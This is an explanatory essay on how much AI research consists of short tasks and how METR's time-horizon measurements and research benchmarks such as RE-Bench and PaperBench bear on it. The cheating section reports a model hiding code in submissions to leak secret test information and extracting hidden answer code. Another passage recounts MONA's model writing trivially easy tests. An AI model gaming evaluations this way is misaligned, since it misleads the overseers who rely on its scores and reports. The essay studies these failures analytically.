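# How much AI research work consists of short tasks, and how far AI task-length measurements can tell us

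## What it means for research work to be short-horizon

AI research is the work of developing and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Much of this work consists of short tasks. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She writes a script that builds the mix, repairs a program that loads it, starts a few small training runs and plots the scores. An AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps unattended) could do each of these tasks separately, and she could check each result. But someone also has to think of changing the data mix, and decide whether a small gain in the scores is real and whether it justifies an expensive training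 run.

How much of AI research could AI do if people used it only for short tasks and judged each task on its own result?

The question of how much research is short-horizon comes partly from proposals for making advanced AI safe. An AI that pursues a long-range goal may do so in ways its users cannot understand and would not want, so some researchers have proposed confining AI to bounded work that a person approves piece by piece. Arbital's *Act based agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, groups together designs that serve only a user's short-term preferences and notes that they have only as much foresight as the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Whether such a restriction is practical depends on how much useful work can be done under it. People who expect AI to automate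 AI research also want to know how much of that research consists of short tasks. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If most research hours go into short tasks, AI could take over most of the labor before it can run a long project by itself.

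### Task length, time horizon and share

The *length* of a task is the time a skilled person with the needed background takes to finish it, regardless of how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Among the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing stock trades, with the goal of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

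The words "with the needed background" matter in that definition because background can greatly change how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in METR's own code. A job that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore take a newcomer two and a half to nine hours.

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which evaluators predict that it will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% (its "50% horizon") or 80% (its "80% horizon"). A *short-horizon task* is a bounded task that a skilled person could finish within a stated time limit, from minutes to a few days, and whose result someone can judge when it ends. The *short-horizon share* is the fraction of research labor hours that people spend on such tasks, and it is defined only for a stated limit.

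People often confuse how long research tasks are, how long a task AI can finish, and how much work researchers hand over to AI. The length of research tasks doesn't depend on AI. The length of task an AI agent can finish, called its time horizon, depends on the agent and the set of test tasks. How much work researchers hand over depends on both lengths, and also on trust, habit, price and how much trouble it is to check the output.

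It is easy to confuse the length of the tasks AI can finish with the share of research that consists of short tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't specify what fraction of OpenAI's research hours they fill, so the announcement doesn't show that AI can now do all the research that comes in pieces of a few days or less. According to the same post, people still choose what the company works on and which findings it follows up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

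An agent's time horizon also doesn't tell us how much work people can delegate to it. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. An agent that needs half as many interventions also does not necessarily save half the labor, since its remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Conversely, a researcher may well delegate a task that the agent could never finish alone, and correct the agent along the way.

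### Counting tasks and counting hours

The definition of the share refers to hours, and the choice matters a great deal. Take an invented but not outlandish month of 160 working hours:

| Task length | Number of tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 80 | 40 |
| Three hours | 20 | 60 |
| Sixty hours | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 101 | 160 |

If the limit for a short task is four hours, 100 of the 101 tasks (99%) are short, but they take up only 100 of the 160 hours (62.5%). The one long task takes up the other 37.5%. The gap is wider with a limit of one hour, where 79% of the tasks are short but they take up only 25% of the hours.

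AI could do "99% of the tasks" in this month and still leave more than a third of the labor untouched. Hours are a better unit than task counts for this question because AI would be replacing labor, but data on hours are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modeled on a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and suggests tracking the fraction of them that AI has automated. Without hours attached, that fraction would give equal weight to a task that fills a researcher's week and one that comes up twice a year.

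Hours do not settle everything, because the sixty-hour task may itself be a chain of short steps. Suppose it is a single experiment, from the initial question to the written result, and suppose it breaks neatly into twenty steps of three hours. Now every hour of the month lies under the four-hour limit and the share is 100%, although the researcher has done exactly the same work. Or suppose that 45 of the sixty hours split off cleanly, while the other 15 go into holding the project together: remembering what failed and why, and working out what to try next. Then the share is 145 out of 160, about 91%. (Those 15 hours probably come in ten-minute stretches too. What keeps them from being separate tasks is that each stretch depends on everything before it.)

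Evaluators have to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and they don't all use the same rule. METR counts a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. By this rule, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Epoch AI splits a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It therefore lists the decision whether to scale up a new training recipe separately, however little time that decision takes within a project. I don't expect either rule to reveal a natural smallest unit.

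Christiano uses chess as an example. A player can have preferences about the outcome of a game, a single move, or one step in the thinking that produces the move, and it is unclear which of these differences matter.

Proposals to confine AI to bounded work rely on chaining short steps together. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and aims only for the person's approval of that step. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to think of them, the two may reach a distant goal that the person could not have reached alone. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research could proceed this way, including short experiments, searches for bugs in code and quick security tests. But he grants that the necessary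 steps may be too hard to check, that developers may fail to build AI with only short-term goals, that someone could easily turn such a system into one that pursues long-term goals, and that AI trained directly on long-term goals may outcompete it.

In one of MONA's experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, taught the model to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. Farquhar and colleagues instead rewarded each step separately, including an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later, and the model stopped writing such tests. But a model trained this way will also not learn excellent strategies that its overseer cannot understand. The overseer still has to make the project's long-range judgments, and the hours spent on them are part of the research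 work too.

### Little work and quick feedback

"Short" can mean that a task takes little working time, or that its result becomes clear quickly. Tasks are often short in both senses, as when a programmer fixes a bug and reruns the program, but some are short in only one. A team may spend one hour deciding to build its next large model around a new method, then need a year to find out whether it chose well. Speeding up a program may take eight hours, but the programmer can measure the speed after every change.

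How well AI does a task may depend more on how quickly feedback arrives than on how little work the task takes. The forum post *Takes on Automating Alignment* observes that recent models seem especially good at long tasks with fast feedback. Training probably explains part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have more trouble using it when nobody can say exactly what would count as success, or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as when choosing what to research next.

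A task is short-horizon if a person can finish it within the limit and someone can judge the result when it ends. The second condition lowers the share of work that qualifies. If five of the 20 three-hour tasks in the invented month are choices that can be judged only much later, the short-horizon hours fall from 100 to 85, and their share of the month falls from 62.5% to 53%.

How many tasks fail the condition depends on what counts as judging a result. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats tasks with a number to push up as the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, though people have a decent record of evaluating it, and conceptual work is harder still, because often the only check is for people to think about it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that later research, or the behavior of systems in use, often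 reveals mistakes that nobody caught during the experiment. Science in most fields corrects itself this way, but in research on whether an AI is safe, the correction may come after a company has deployed the system. A strict reading of "judged when it ends" therefore excludes a good deal of everyday experimental work from the share, while a reading that only requires passing a set of tests includes it.

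### What the available evidence observes

Timed task suites and research benchmarks test AI agents on tasks that an evaluator picked, and the results are evidence of how long a task AI can finish. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not perfectly represent the average stretch of a researcher's or engineer's work. Chan and colleagues find that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the other work, such as generating and ranking ideas. Epoch AI illustrates the gap by contrasting fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

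Finding out how long research tasks are requires studying what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* did this because evaluators had been choosing test tasks piecemeal, by intuition. Interviews and task lists show what the work consists of. Time-use data could show how many hours each part takes, and Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time.

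Records from inside AI companies come closest to showing what work people hand over to AI. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers the use of agents inside the company, how researchers spend their time, the code they change and the experiments they run. Outsiders see only what the company allows. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

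Experiments and surveys estimate how much more researchers get done with AI, which is called *labor uplift*. An experiment can compare people working with and without AI, while a survey relies on people's own estimates. Neither directly measures the share of research work made up of short tasks, because uplift also depends on the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its output. To convert a time horizon into a research speedup, METR wants measurements of that time from sources such as screen recordings or coding tool logs.

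## Timed task suites: how an AI agent's time horizon is measured

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI can finish use a method that Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in 2025. They gave the same tasks to people and to AI agents, timed the people, and worked out each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This puts a three-second question about file names and a 30-hour programming job on one scale. The result also depends on many decisions about which tasks to include, whom to time and what counts as success, some of which can double or halve an agent's horizon.

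### From timed experts to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. They wrote 66 themselves, each a single step that takes a software developer between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours, and the last seven were eight-hour problems from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering. A program scores every task. The researchers estimate that a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and that a task has to take about an hour before anyone would pay for it as a separate job.

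METR then hired people to do the tasks and timed them. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

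The length of a task is the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts: multiply the times together and take the root that matches their number. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, where an ordinary average would be two and a half. This suits a scale on which the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen, and it keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Failed attempts don't count at all. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR set aside nearly half of its data on everything longer than a minute. (RE-Bench works differently. Its tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it scores at least as well as people did on average after about that long.)

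Next, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Many of the tasks are variations on a theme, so it gave less weight to each task in a large family. Finally, it fitted a curve to each agent's results. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. Fitting the curve means choosing the h and β that best match the successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

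The same formula gives the 80% horizon. It can be rearranged as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The expression in brackets is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the 50% horizon. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the task has to be ln 4/β doublings shorter. The slope therefore fixes the gap between the two horizons. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

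| Slope β | Doublings between the two horizons | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2 hours |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 24 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to gentle slopes of between about 0.54 and 0.69. With a slope of 0.6, the ten-hour agent would succeed at 65% of tasks that take a person five hours, 35% of twenty-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks.

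In principle, the formula gives a horizon for any success rate. The same agent's 99% horizon would be about three minutes, roughly 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for two reasons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. They would also be much more sensitive to mistakes in the tasks, since even a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were broken.

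A success rate of 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR says that agents show a mix of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, solved around a third every time, failed around a third every time and had mixed results on the others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. For 83% of agent-task pairs, every run ended the same way, while independent runs would have agreed in only about 60% of cases. Retrying a failed task therefore often doesn't help, and much of what an agent can do depends on something other than task length.

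### Longer tasks, but few human timings

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than in the old suite, and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks in the suite lack a valid timing, so the missing timings are disproportionately among the long tasks, where the horizons of the best agents now lie.

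METR measured several older models again on the new suite. The 50% horizons below come with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 60 min (32 to 106 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
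| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its test, although the model was the same. METR attributes most of such changes to the different tasks and random noise, and a small part to new software for running the tests. Adding long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

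The growth rate also depends on the tasks and the start date. Since 2019, horizons have doubled about every 196 days on both suites. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it is 109 days on the original and 89 on the new one. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect that part of the difference comes from how people estimated the lengths of the SWE-bench tasks.

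Agents soon caught up with the larger suite as well. Ajeya Cotra of METR counts 19 software engineering tasks in it that would take a person more than eight hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time in February 2026, and four reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails. If there are hardly any, they have to extend the fitted curve past the data, and a few runs on a few tasks with estimated lengths can change the measured time horizon by days.

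On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, so the growth did not stop at the limit of the original tasks. It also found that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

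Long tasks are expensive to time. METR typically gets about four attempts at a task. At that rate, a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of paid work, and six such tasks would take almost as much as all the attempts in the original study. Some of the people would also fail, and METR already has to estimate the length of tasks that nobody has finished. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human completion time is getting harder to measure as tasks get longer, and that it was probably never enough to explain how difficult a task is. The post suggests tracking several features of each task, including the combined cost of the people and AI needed to finish it.

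### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

The method also assumes that evaluators can tell whether an agent has done the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

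Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied.

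It makes more sense to count a cheating run as a failure than as a success, since the agent didn't do the work. But this may understate what the agent can do. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that models might sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. Even so, the score that counts cheating runs as failures is probably the better measure of how much labor AI can take over. A researcher who asks for a faster program and gets one that only fools the speed test still has to write the program, and has also lost the time it took to notice. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might do more honest work for a user who gives clearer instructions.

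The three scores lead to the same conclusion if the task limit is as low as four hours. Even the strictest score's interval starts at five hours, so Sol would succeed at more than half of the suite's four-hour tasks however METR treated the cheating. The treatment does matter if the limit is several days or the required success rate is higher. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be a little over two hours on the strict score and about 14 hours with the cheating runs left out.

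All these numbers depend on METR noticing the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and then several people review them. If a model hid its cheating well enough to avoid detection, its fake successes would raise its measured time horizon.

### Is difficulty proportional to length?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes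 from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, they split the tasks into five groups, fitted their curves on four and predicted the results on the fifth. They kept related tasks in the same group so that the curves weren't tested on near copies of the tasks they were fitted to. Their curves predicted the held-out results better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures, although the margins of error on some are wide.

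The estimates changed most for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding does little to undermine today's horizons of many hours. It does suggest that separating five-minute research tasks from twenty-minute ones is of little use, since they are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than the 30 hours covered by the data. If it levelled off there, measured horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement in the models.

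They also found that a plain ability score for each model, fitted without converting it into hours, matches METR's published horizons almost perfectly once rescaled. This supports using the horizons to rank models or follow their progress. The hours themselves may be less reliable, because METR's numbers might measure general ability and only approximate the length of task that a model can finish.

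The shape of the curve matters more at high success rates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles, compared METR's formula with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the AI had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Both formulas ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the exponential formula implies that the 80% horizon is only 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon for every model, while Kwa and colleagues' fits gave a factor of four to six. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon would be more than three hours under the exponential formula and about two hours under Kwa and colleagues' fits.

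### How long did the task really take?

Fitting the curve also assumes that the length of each task is known exactly. But people vary a lot in how fast they work, and METR has only a few timings for most tasks and none for many. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. Random error in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider, a small change given how wide they already were. A systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than the right comparison group by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anything from 4 hours 20 minutes to 23 hours.

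Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the human times by the same factor changes each agent's horizon but not the number of doublings between agents. If an agent's horizon is two hours and its successor's is eight, making all the human times 2.3 times longer raises the horizons to 4.6 and 18.4 hours, which are still two doublings apart. Kwa and colleagues were likewise more confident in their trend than in any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together.

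This is reassuring for a forecaster who only wants the growth rate, but it doesn't help someone estimating the short-horizon share, because that share is defined by a limit in actual hours. If an agent's measured horizon is five hours but its true horizon is 2 hours 10 minutes, it will fail more than half of the four-hour tasks it seemed able to do.

Some of the errors have a known direction. METR's average leaves out everyone who failed, and people who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the other direction. Noise in the task lengths makes the link between length and success look weaker than it is, so the fitted curve comes out too flat. For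 the strongest models, which succeed at most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons come out too high. METR's best guess is that correcting this would lower them by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%. If the central estimates are right, the two corrections to the 50% horizon roughly cancel, since multiplying by 1.28 to 1.47 and then by 0.7 gives 0.90 to 1.03. But the second correction is too uncertain for us to be confident that they do.

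The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then be longer than their measured times suggest, and the newest models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The choice of comparison group matters even more when the work depends on knowing a project well. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues also tested AI agents on the issues in METR's own code that took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. By that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a 50% chance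 of completing a job that takes an experienced maintainer somewhere between 33 minutes and two hours. The experiment was small and used one organization's code, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But researchers usually work on projects they know well, so comparing their task times directly with METR's horizons will make AI look able to do more of their work than it can.

### Test tasks and research work

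METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a program to score, so that the comparison between people and agents would be fair. A high horizon is good evidence that an agent can finish long pieces of work of that kind. It may even understate what agents can do when the goal is especially clear. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, longer than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest they could manage.

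Most work is less neatly defined than the tasks in these suites. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people use the chart, calls many of the tasks "extremely unrealistic" and quotes METR's own list of the ways they differ from real ones. Because a program must be able to score the result, the tasks leave less room for open-ended solutions and value judgments. They also involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and their limits on resources are loose. A researcher who shares a fixed budget of computing time with four colleagues and has to decide which of two half-working experiments to keep faces all of these difficulties at once.

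Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seems to have delayed progress without stopping it. But even the messier tasks were clean enough for a program to score. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the output as a whole instead of using automatic tests. This suggests that some of the successes used to calculate time horizons would not satisfy a colleague who had to use the result.

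Outside software, task length may be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of paid work. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The same agent may therefore have very different horizons for writing code and for interpreting a puzzling experiment, and a single number for "research" would hide the difference.

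The mix of task lengths in the suite is also no evidence of the mix in research. Of the original 170 tasks, 66 (39%) take thirty seconds or less, but together they would take a person at most 33 minutes. METR included so many because it needed easy questions to measure models as weak as GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. Likewise, METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 because it wanted to measure stronger models.

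One team might spend 70% of its hours on self-contained, checkable tasks of under four hours, while another spends 20% of its hours on such tasks and the rest on long investigations where each result changes the plan. METR would report the same horizon for an agent whichever team used it, but the agent might take over most of the first team's work and relatively little of the second's. The first item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a valid time horizon is whether the tasks are representative of real ones, and they assume this is true for their analysis.

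## Benchmarks built from AI research tasks

A time horizon averages over many kinds of software work, and most of METR's tasks aren't AI research. Other benchmarks consist entirely of research tasks, such as speeding up a training program, replicating a published paper's experiments, or trying to answer an open question. Few of them include human timings, so they add little to what we know about how long research tasks take people. They are better evidence of which parts of research AI can do and which parts hardly anyone has tested.

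### RE-Bench and the return on extra time

RE-Bench, published in 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, has seven environments, each with a starting solution, powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and a score to improve. In one, the aim is to write a faster GPU program for a standard calculation. In another, it is to predict from small experiments which settings would work best with a much larger training budget. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong solution prepared by the researchers scores 1. For comparison, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. About 82% of the attempts scored above 0, and 24% matched or beat the prepared solution.

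With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but people improved their scores more with each additional hour.

This return on extra time is a different measure from task length. To measure a task's length, evaluators record how long people take to reach a set result. Wijk and colleagues instead recorded what experts achieved in a fixed time. Most of their tasks have no natural end, since someone can nearly always make a program a little faster. The experts stopped at eight hours because their time was up.

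Suppose an agent scores 0.5 after one hour and 0.55 after eight, while a researcher scores 0.1 after one hour and 0.7 after eight. The agent saves her most of a working day if 0.5 is good enough, but she still has to do much of the work herself if the project needs 0.7. The short-horizon share of research work also depends on how good the result must be. Under a four-hour limit, optimization work like this counts as short if the researcher would accept what she has after four hours, but not if she would keep going for a week.

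The experts' 32 hours in RE-Bench were also made up of four separate eight-hour attempts, none of which built on the others. Wijk and colleagues kept the best score of the four. Retrying helps a great deal by itself. If every attempt had the same 24% chance of matching the prepared solution, the best of four would match it 67% of the time (1 − 0.76⁴). The experts' lead at 32 hours is therefore weak evidence about who would do better on a single 32-hour project.

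That lead has probably shrunk or disappeared. Even on METR's strictest count, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is longer than the eight hours METR assigns to RE-Bench's tasks. With a slope of 0.6, Sol would pass about 57% of eight-hour tasks, although this is an estimate for eight-hour tasks in general, not a RE-Bench score.

Agents have also beaten people at similar work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including a report by the company Prime Intellect that agents had exceeded its human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR now tests new models on a version of the contest with a limited budget. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the model's result on this test, along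 with information from Anthropic.

### Repeating published research and beating published records

Replicating a paper involves more of the research process than speeding up one program. In PaperBench, which Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, an agent reads a machine-learning paper, writes the code from scratch and runs the experiments. The benchmark uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading conference. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers divided the replications into 8,316 items, which a language model grades separately.

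The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. Machine-learning PhDs also tried to replicate three of the papers. The best of three human attempts reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 27%. As in RE-Bench, the model was ahead in the first hours and people overtook it later. These scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current agents.

PaperBench shows how far a research project can be broken into small pieces. Its 8,316 items come to about 416 per paper, even though the original work may have taken months. But the researchers wrote the list after the project had succeeded. It includes the experiments that ended up in the paper and leaves out most of the abandoned ideas and the time spent working out what to do next. An estimate of the short-horizon share based on such a list would probably be too high, because the missing hours are the hardest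 to split up.

CORE-Bench makes replication easier by giving agents the original code and data, so they only have to reproduce the results. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication testing to other scientific disciplines.

Replication has a known answer. In AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses for its experiments, agents instead try to match or beat the best published result. Its 20 tasks come from recent machine-learning papers in fields such as language modeling, mathematics and bioinformatics. An agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on one high-end GPU, but no code to start from. Its score is:

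score = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_min)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

Here s is the agent's raw result, s_min is the worst result of any agent, s_best is the best published result and s_opt is a perfect result. Because of the logarithm, an improvement of a given size raises the score more when the result is already close to perfect. Suppose the worst agent gets every answer wrong and the best published method gets 99% right. An agent that gets 90% right has cut the error rate from 100% to 10%, and scores 0.5. To score 1, it has to cut the error rate to 1%.

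A published record is a demanding standard, but it isn't a human baseline in METR's sense because nobody timed the people who set it. One record may have taken a week and another a year. The 24 hours are machine time. AIRS-Bench can therefore show that agents have matched the published state of the art on a problem, but not how many hours of research work that replaces. MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past Kaggle competitions (public data science contests), has human leaderboards but the same limitation.

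### Research questions without a score

Some developers have tested AI on the whole research process, from idea to finished text, by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at a 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewing is a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues point to an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. AI can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to report.

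Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike any it has processed before. The original researchers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

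The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, and full access to a computer and the web. They did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

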